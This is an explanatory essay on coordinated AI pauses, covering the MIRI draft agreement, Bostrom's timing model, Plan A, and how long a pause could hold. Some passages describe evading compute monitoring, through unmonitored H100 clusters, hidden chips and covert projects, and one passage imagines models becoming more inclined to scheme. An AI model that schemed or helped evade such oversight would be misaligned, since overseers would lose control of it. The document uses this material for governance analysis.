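# What to do during a long AI pause, and how to end it

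## What is a coordinated AI pause, and what does it leave undecided?

A coordinated AI pause is an agreement among the states that can build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) to stop or cap its further development. No such agreement exists yet, though several people have drafted one.

Four terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Compute is the calculation used to produce an AI model (training) or to run the finished model (inference). Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication.

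The case for a pause starts from how developers build AI models. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numerical weights that determine a model's behaviour, and no one can tell from the weights what the model will do in a new situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence, and that a misaligned one could permanently disempower humanity. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey proves little about the real odds, but it shows that the worry is common inside the field. Britain's AI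 Security Institute, the government body that studies AI risks, wrote in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Some people want a pause for other reasons, such as the risk of mass unemployment or of power concentrating in whoever builds superintelligence first.

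### Four things people call a pause

The smallest kind of pause is a short halt by one company. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company can do this without asking anyone, but its rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues reckon that even if the whole United States stopped alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

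A fixed-term freeze holds AI capabilities at roughly their level on the day of the agreement until a date the parties choose in advance. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, proposed something close to this in a March 2023 open letter, which asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The date is the only condition for ending a fixed-term freeze, so the freeze ends even if no one has learned anything in the meantime.

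In a managed slowdown, capabilities still rise, but slowly and under joint rules. Two American companies have proposed related domestic measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked for slower capability gains so that work on risks could keep up. His later proposals for legislation include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. OpenAI wants "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wants developers to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each new threshold. It suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. None of these proposals is a treaty, and a national law would not bind developers elsewhere.

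*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar before the US Congress, would ban superintelligence with no end date, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and model reviews in place. The bill counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include much of what most people call AGI.

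People arguing for or against "a pause" could mean any of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," then says in the next sentence that the field needs to slow down.

### A worked example: the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has no expiry date, and its limits would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. The limits might be lifted once the alignment field had a years-long record of success, among other conditions. The United States and China would form an Executive Council to run the agreement. They would offer other states security and access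 to permitted AI in return for joining, and sanction those that still refused.

The core rule concerns the compute that goes into a single training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval; inspectors monitor the run and check that it uses only approved methods |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no approval or monitoring |

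The agreement's upper limit on training compute is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the agreement, nobody could train either model again, though people could keep using them. The drafters chose such a strict limit because no one knows at what scale the danger begins, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

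A limit on compute does little unless someone can monitor the chips. Member states would therefore locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and have inspectors verify how their owners use them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 H100s provide. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. By a rough calculation, 16 unmonitored H100s running at half that speed could pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week without anyone noticing, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

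The agreement also restricts research. Its drafters call this "normally a bad idea", but they argue that better algorithms would otherwise let people get around the limits on compute. Historically, better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. If a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of signing, then after *t* years it takes 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ. This falls to 10²², the level below which anyone may train freely, after a little more than four years, when 3ᵗ = 100. At that rate, people could soon do on small clusters what the agreement had forbidden on large ones, and eventually on home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not think anyone should monitor. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold by itself. An approach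 other than deep learning might also need far less compute from the start.

States would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. The drafters think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

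People keep the AI systems they have, and chip factories keep working. Developers may train small models freely, and the agreement explicitly allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The drafters acknowledge that the world forgoes useful capabilities, the United States gives up its lead, and governments acquire monitoring powers that they could abuse.

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues concentrates on training and leaves inference largely alone, which makes sense only if nobody has yet built a model that is dangerous to run. They write that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI research, controls would have to cover its use as well. A year later the AI Security Institute judged that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". An agreement signed now on the 2025 terms might therefore start from a more dangerous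 position than its drafters had planned for.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different approach, Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments manage a slowdown to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. One reader, commenting on the group's announcement, also mentions a Plan S and links it to the "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

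### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding pause is in force. The closest international arrangement is a new channel between Washington and Beijing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that in late September the two governments set up a dialogue that was to meet by November and agreed on a direct line for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts. The American text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI", because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither text commits anyone to limits on development.

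Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also reached an understanding at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, disclosed it, but no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent added that the two countries would keep competing regardless, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days earlier, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump said at the APEC summit in the same city that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

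It would be a stretch to call this the beginning of a pause. But MIRI's proposal does sketch a staged route to its agreement, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. An incident line would fit in that first stage, though the process could just as easily stop there.

Calls to slow AI development have meanwhile become louder and more official. On 30 November Amodei published his outline for legislation, which includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI). The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants members of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, while Britain leads the group. He conceded that the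 world could not wait that long to act.

Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that only a ban would be enough. His co-sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders, told the Senate in December that AI was a national emergency and plans to reintroduce their bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Given his stated position, Trump seems unlikely to sign it.

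### Winning the peace

Signing an AI pause would leave undecided what people do in the decades that follow, and on what terms they restart AI development or decide not to. People speak of "winning the peace" after a war for a similar reason: victory settles little beyond who won, so the winner needs a plan for what follows. The US Army opened a school to train officers for military government in 1942, three years before Germany surrendered. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks with much less detailed plans for afterwards, and looting and then an insurgency followed.

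David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants AI development stopped, thinks this planning can wait. He argues that if your house is burning, you put out the fire before you consider whether to go on living there. Next you check that nothing is still smouldering, assess the damage (including whatever you broke while fighting the fire), and find out how it started before you decide whether to turn the stove back on.

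Krueger also has a political reason for leaving open what happens after AI development stops. People who agree that AI should stop may want very different things from it later, so a campaign that raises that question could lose allies. He also thinks that everyone should have a say in what comes next, and that the public will need time to learn enough about AI to take part in the decision. His ideas for what to do during the stop involve social reform more than technical research, but he does not make the stop depend on them.

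The analogy is strongest for a unilateral act. A householder can put out a fire without anyone's consent, and it stays out once it is fully extinguished, but a pause needs rivals to agree and to keep agreeing year after year. Each will ask where it would stand when the limits lift. The United States would be giving up a lead. China, which Bessent describes as probably many years behind in chips, could fear that a freeze would fix it in second place. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is at bottom a worry about how a pause would end. Leaving the exit terms for later does not address that worry, and might itself prevent the agreement.

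Krueger writes that he is not much concerned about what happens after a pause, unless uncertainty about it stops the pause from occurring. Whether it would is a guess, since no government has yet had to accept or refuse a real offer. But people who draft actual texts seem to find it hard to leave out how a pause would end. According to Scher and colleagues, the public statement against superintelligence of late 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, asks for a prohibition that would lift only once scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until a regulator is ready.

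Too much detail could also prevent an agreement, because each condition for restarting gives the parties something else to dispute before they sign. The MIRI draft takes a middle course by suggesting conditions for lifting the limits but leaving the details open. It also requires only a small number of parties to consent to any change. Two rivals could perhaps sign such an agreement while still disagreeing about what they want AI for.

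## Should a pause ever end, and how long should it last?

Few people who want AI development to stop want it to stop forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a worldwide ban with no time limit. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that even they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, with genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through it.

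### Never, decades, years or no pause

Some people would never build smarter-than-human AI. H.F., a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked in early 2024 why humanity can't accept the human condition as it was before such AI became a serious prospect. In that future, people would remain the dominant intelligence on Earth for 10,000 years or more, and each would still die within about a century of being born. H.F. later doubted that anyone could stop technological progress permanently. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would give up only systems that are at once general, autonomous and highly capable, and would build "tool AI" instead. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suspects that such tools would deliver less than Aguirre hopes.

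Yudkowsky and Soares, like Scher and colleagues, would wait for decades because they think alignment is nowhere near solved. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers a managed slowdown to a freeze, mainly because he doubts an agreement would last. If the risk of breakdown were very low, he would rate the two about equally, but he thinks the freeze should still end, probably within about 30 to 100 years. Pandemics, nuclear war and covert AI projects would threaten the world for as long as the freeze lasted.

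Others put the length in years. The AI Futures Project's Plan A reaches superintelligence ten years after the deal. Carlsmith expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back for at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer. Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), mostly arrives at a pause of months or a few years, and he would begin it only once AGI exists.

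Some people oppose any pause, including Amodei, though he wants a slower pace. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that delaying a cure is not the same as harming the sick. In the reader's example, a cancer patient can sue the factory that emitted the carcinogen, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. A supporter of acceleration replied that a government that blocks AI-driven medicine is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. He also conceded that his case depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

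These people disagree about facts (how dangerous AI is now, and how fast research can make it safer) and about whose lives count. Bostrom's model lets us vary these assumptions one at a time.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, asking what would be best for the people alive today. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it.

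His simplest version offers only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left (global life expectancy of roughly 73, minus a median age a little over 30). With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and 1/0.0007 gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

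(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. The choice between building it now and never building it is also artificial, because people could wait for the risk to fall.

The next version therefore adds time. Before launch, each person has a yearly risk of death *m₀* = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch it drops to *m₁* = 1/1,400. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p₀* and shrinks as safety research advances, so that after *t* years it is *p₀*e^(−*rt*). If risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105. The average person's expected remaining years are then

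E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m₀t*)) / *m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)) / *m₁*

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. E(*t*) is highest when the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

With risk falling by a tenth each year, this comes to 18.6%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to get there. The starting risk affects how long people wait but not the risk they finally accept, unless it is already below that level, in which case they launch at once. These are some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

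| Relative fall in risk each year | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

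A very long pause makes sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate speed. Very fast research would soon make it safe to end the pause, and if research is very slow, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

Bostrom then changes his assumptions one by one. The table follows two cases through these changes, each row keeping the changes above it:

| Assumptions | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
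|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| People value each later year 3% less | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Extra years matter less the more one has | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefits of success lie centuries away and so count for less. A better life after success shortens it. The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of doubling their remaining years. These assumptions hardly matter in the first case, but in the second, where safety research is slow, the wait ranges from 14 to 76 years, so the model gives little guidance on how long to pause.

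The old and the sick have less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young, and a planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off would launch sooner. Better medicine is a reason to launch later. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would be no worse for present people than a wait of under ten years is now. Readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because his main results assume there won't be one.

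### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. He thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Before then, they can study only weaker, related systems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. Risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. In another scenario, AGI is five years away by default, but people can speed it up. If the initial risk is 50%, it is best to get AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, which is 3.7 years earlier than if people neither sped it up nor paused.

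The dates 1.3 and 6.3 are exactly the points at which Bostrom assumed progress would slow down. He had to guess that schedule, and his guess largely determines the answer.

A freeze signed today would stop AI development well short of AGI or, in Bostrom's metaphor, stop the ship well outside the harbour. Whether that is a mistake depends on how safely people could study a finished AGI in a laboratory, and on whether rival governments could agree to stop at just the right moment, when they already had AGI. Anyone who shares the worry of Scher and colleagues that no one knows where the danger begins would not want development to go much further. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

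### Counting future generations

In Bostrom's model, human extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because the loss of all later generations adds nothing. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future people. He also doubts that the model describes what present people want. He thinks most of them would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone ran such a risk. Other readers pointed out that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by letting a few people rule the rest forever.

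Bostrom replied, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he would not call this the correct moral view. He sees it as part of a more plausible view, and thinks that part is worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on people alive today than on people who might live in future ages. That's true, but a government can spend little on future people and still care whether there will be any.

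In a 2003 paper he had worked through the opposite view, that if all possible future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point can justify a delay of over 10 million years.

A small change to the model shows what this does to a pause. Suppose the aim is for civilisation to reach a good future with superintelligence, however many individuals die of old age on the way. Delay then costs only the chance that something else destroys civilisation first, which Carlsmith puts, for illustration, at 0.1% a year. Call this *b*. The chance of success after *t* years is e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)), and it peaks when the risk from AI has fallen to *b* / (*b* + *r*). Starting from a risk of 50%, the two views compare as follows:

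| Relative fall in risk each year | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait with future generations as the priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | About 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | About 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | About 8 years |

In the middle row, the risk at launch is now about 0.9%, down from 18.6%. The result is sensitive to *b*. If other dangers had a 1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, the 38 years would shrink to about 17.

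This calculation assigns no value to a civilisation that survives but never builds superintelligence. People who oppose ever building it reject that assumption. If ordinary human life already contains most of what is worth having, superintelligence offers little beyond protection from other dangers, and people could seek that protection in other ways. I don't see how a model could settle this, because the disagreement is about what makes the future good.

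### Could a pause become permanent?

These dates will hold only if someone can end the pause on time. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause might instead become a ban. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. Governments might pass an open-ended ban from the start. They might keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power turned into a phase-out of every plant. Or regulators might set requirements so strict that nobody could meet them.

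Barnett expects a pause to be extended by default because no one knows how to prove an AI system safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. If the law demands proof, developers may be unable to supply it for decades. Meanwhile, an overhang could build up, so that each year of waiting would make the jump in capabilities after the pause larger and resuming more frightening. He also thinks that holding a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, and that the damage to institutions would outlast the pause.

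Bostrom adds that hesitation could prolong a pause. People who have agreed to launch AGI on a certain date may think "not today" whenever the date comes round, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. The people in charge will also tend to be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting will usually suit them. Competition would normally end this hesitation, but a coordinated pause is meant to remove competition.

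Supporters of a pause reply that it would end when the world agrees either that AI is safe or that the risk is worth taking. That doesn't answer Barnett, who doubts that such agreement would come. A better reply is that a later generation can end a pause that has lasted too long, whereas nobody can undo extinction. The future-generations model gives rough figures for this difference. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of reaching a good future is about 95% if people launch in year 38, the best date. It is 87% if they launch a century later than that, and 81% if they launch after only nine years. So on that view a pause that ends very late does less harm than one that ends much too early, but a pause that never ends rules out the good future altogether. For people alive today, a pause that runs a century too long is nearly as bad as a permanent one.

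Barnett also opposes a long pause because he concluded, when GPT-4 was new, that the arguments for an AI catastrophe lacked firm evidence. Someone who thinks the danger is greater could accept his whole argument about hardening and still want a long pause.

### Restraint with its costs admitted

Carlsmith concedes much of this but still argues for a pause. He first addresses people who oppose restraint but admit that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if it slows down. He writes that their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying. He wants the world to prepare now so that it can slow down if the evidence gets worse.

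He acknowledges that international restraint tends to concentrate power over AI in few hands and could let authoritarian states gain an advantage. A badly run pause could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He accepts that these harms could outweigh the benefits of the kinds of pause actually available, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. He therefore says his case is strongest for an ideal pause, one that binds everyone and that people can start and stop rationally.

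Carlsmith also criticises his own side. Some advocates would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly it is falling, and some would resume only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. He thinks such absolute standards are a mistake because waiting has risks too. He would rather have a standard for each new level of capability, one that developers could meet and people could revise as circumstances change.

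### When another year stops being worth it

The alternative to an absolute standard is a marginal rule, under which the pause continues for another year only while the reduction in risk from that year outweighs the losses from the delay.

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year. One percentage point of extinction risk, spread over 8 billion people, equals 80 million expected deaths. So even if a successful launch would end nearly all deaths immediately, a year's delay would save as many present lives as it lost if it cut the risk by about 0.75 points. Treatments would take time to reach everyone, so the delay would lose fewer lives than this assumes. Carlsmith, who uses the same death rate and an illustrative 0.1% for other existential dangers, concludes that waiting is justified if it lowers the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point a year. He thinks safety research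 could easily achieve that for years, though perhaps not for decades.

Take the earlier example again, with a risk of 50% that falls by a tenth of its current level each year:

| Years waited | Risk if launched then | Fall in risk from one more year | The rule says launch if a year of delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 points | |
| 5 | 30% | 3.0 points | |
| 9 | 19% | 1.9 points | 2.5% of present people (Bostrom's basic model) |
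| 20 | 6% | 0.6 points | 0.75% of present people (the actual death rate) |
| 38 | 0.9% | 0.09 points | A 0.1% chance of some other existential catastrophe |

The thresholds sit slightly below the stated costs because delay costs people nothing in the cases where the launch would have killed them anyway.

The gap between year 9 and year 20 shows a weakness in Bostrom's figures. He assumes a constant risk of death and an average of 40 remaining years, which together imply that 2.5% of people die each year, about three times the real rate. Most deaths come late in life, so fewer people would die during a short wait than his model implies. The correct date for people alive today is probably between years 9 and 20, because their death rate would rise as they aged.

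In practice, nobody will know the exact risk. Bostrom models this with imperfect safety tests and finds that people do better if they base the launch date on the results than if they fix it in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

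The rule can also give a badly wrong answer if people apply it one year at a time. Suppose the risk would stay at 50% for 15 years, while a slow project matured, and then drop to 5%. A government that looked only one year ahead would see no reduction in risk from waiting, so it would launch immediately, and people alive now would have a 50% chance of surviving. If it waited the 15 years, about 11% of them would die of ordinary causes first, but their overall chance of living to see a successful launch would be about 85%. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to consider how the risk will change over the whole period ahead, including the effect of projects that won't reduce it for a decade or more.

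## How long could a pause hold?

A plan that needs 38 years is of little use if the agreement behind it lasts six. Governments can abandon a pause, neglect it or cheat on it. Even if they uphold it, better algorithms can make its limits ineffective.

### Leaving, neglecting, cheating

A country may leave a pause treaty because its new president doesn't share the fears of the one who signed, or because it has fallen out with another member over something unrelated to AI, as has happened with arms control treaties. *Article XV*, the withdrawal clause of a draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is meant to deter withdrawal. A state that withdraws must hand its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment over to international control or make them permanently inoperable. Other members may still act against it if they find credible evidence that it is working on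 superintelligence. These terms might keep a small country in the treaty, but the United States or China seems unlikely to dismantle its data centres in order to leave, and trying to force either of them could start a war.

Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can show a government that its rival broke a rule, but can't give it a reason to stay in the pause as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

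Neglect is harder to notice. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A imagined how it might happen. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method has also made the model smarter, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. No disaster has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. A month later, researchers find signs that the models have become more inclined to scheme, though nobody has left the agreement. The story is fictional, and it applies more to Plan A than to a freeze, because regulators under Plan A would judge new methods one at a time, while a flat ban on large training runs would give them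 fewer close calls.

A government could also stay in the pause and cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, while American law would hold the United States to the rules. That is an opinion about motives, but even a mistaken suspicion can weaken a pause, because a government that believes its rival has a secret project has a reason to start one too.

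Such a project might have only a small share of the world's chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan predicts inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. A state that had hidden the other 1.5% would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors. One author of the plan estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert only about 0.5% of the world's compute.

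The absolute number of hidden chips matters more than the percentage. Suppose 100,000 chips are enough for a dangerous project. Inspectors would have to account for 99% of all AI chips if the world had 10 million, and 99.95% if it had 200 million.

### The odds, and what follows from them

Eli Lifland estimates a roughly 35 to 40% risk that a slowdown or pause agreement breaks down within five years, with outright collapse and gradual decay contributing about equally. Plan A puts the risk over ten years at about 50% (Friedman gives its figure as 48%). One of its authors separately estimates a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes Plan A or gets far enough to force everyone else to act.

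These numbers are judgements with no measurements behind them. The world has never had an AI pause, and Lifland says his error bars are wide. Their implications are still worth working out.

The hazard is the chance that a pause still in force will break down in the coming year. If 37.5% of pauses fail within five years, 62.5% survive, and the share *s* that survives each year satisfies

*s*⁵ = 0.625, so *s* ≈ 0.91

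which is a yearly hazard of about 9%. Between years five and ten, survival falls from 62.5% to 50%. Then *s*⁵ = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, and the hazard is between 4 and 5%. Going past ten years requires another assumption:

| Years after signing | Still holding if the hazard stays at 4.4% after year 5 | Still holding if it stays at 9% throughout | Still holding if it drops to 1% after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
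| 10 | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 20 | 32% | 15% | 45% |
| 30 | 20% | 6% | 41% |
| 50 | 8% | 1% | 33% |

On the middle course, shown in the second column, about one pause in five lasts 30 years. The 9.4-year wait from Bostrom's basic model has a roughly even chance of running its full length, and the 38-year wait that puts future generations first has about one chance in seven.

The hazard might well fall with time, because fragile agreements break early and leave the sturdier ones. It might also rise, as algorithms improve and the temptation to use them grows. The table's last row runs from 1% to 33%, so any judgment about whether a 50-year pause is realistic depends mostly on assumptions about what happens after year ten.

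The risk of a covert project adds to the risk of breakdown. If the two were independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. But they probably overlap, since the discovery of a secret project is one of the more likely ways for an agreement to collapse.

Lifland guesses that a freeze would break down sooner than a managed slowdown, though he isn't confident. Under a slowdown, better AI could help people develop technologies that make the agreement more stable. People who prefer a freeze reply that "don't train new models" is a simple rule and everyone can see when somebody breaks it, whereas a slowdown lets AI companies keep advancing and requires a new judgement at every step. Their argument seems to be a good reason to think a freeze would better resist gradual erosion. It is a weaker reason to think a freeze would prevent withdrawal, since a president can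 leave a simple treaty as easily as a complicated one.

### A cap that loosens by itself

Suppose the MIRI draft's ban on algorithm research works fairly well, and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year instead of the historical threefold. After *t* years, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is then worth 1.5ᵗ times what it was worth on the day of signing. At several possible rates, the effective size of a legal training run grows like this:

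| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 6 times | 38 times |
| 1.5-fold | 58 times | 3,300 times |
| 1.7-fold (half the historical pace) | 240 times | 59,000 times |
| 3-fold (the historical pace) | 59,000 times | 3.5 billion times |

If training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, someone could legally train the equivalent of DeepSeek-R1, which used four times the compute cap, after about three and a half years. After 20 years, one legal run would be equivalent to more than 800 DeepSeek-R1 training runs.

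Nobody knows which row would apply. The historical pace comes from years when companies had more compute for experiments each year, and many improvements help only in very large training runs. One participant in the Plan A discussion thinks about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a strict cap would block much of it. The commenter who came up with the hypothetical Indian company is more pessimistic, and doubts that regulators could slow the pace by more than half.

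The table also assumes smooth progress. Sudden discoveries of algorithms that need far less compute are rare, according to a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Another reader of the plan thinks researchers will probably find such an algorithm and publish it. He would therefore restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, make passing it on a serious crime, and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

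But both governments would then learn of a very efficient algorithm at the same time, and either could run it in secret. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. The reader accepts that his scheme would mainly buy time.

### Overhang

During a pause, hardware and ideas that nobody may use to build stronger AI keep accumulating. This accumulation is called the overhang, and all of it becomes usable at once if the agreement breaks. The MIRI draft lets chip factories keep working, so the stock of chips would grow under its terms. These chips would legally run permitted AI, but their owners could switch them to training.

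Plan A would create a much larger overhang, because it deliberately expands compute while holding software back. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. By Plan A's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the deal, and a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

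A commenter on the online copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute is not the only input. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips will not make it faster. This is a strong objection to the 600-fold figure, which depends on a rule of thumb holding over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But even a process 25 times faster would leave governments almost no time to react.

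A pause would also create an overhang of ideas. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, including those that the governments then ban as too dangerous, so a cheater could immediately use years of banned methods. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough hardware to try this.

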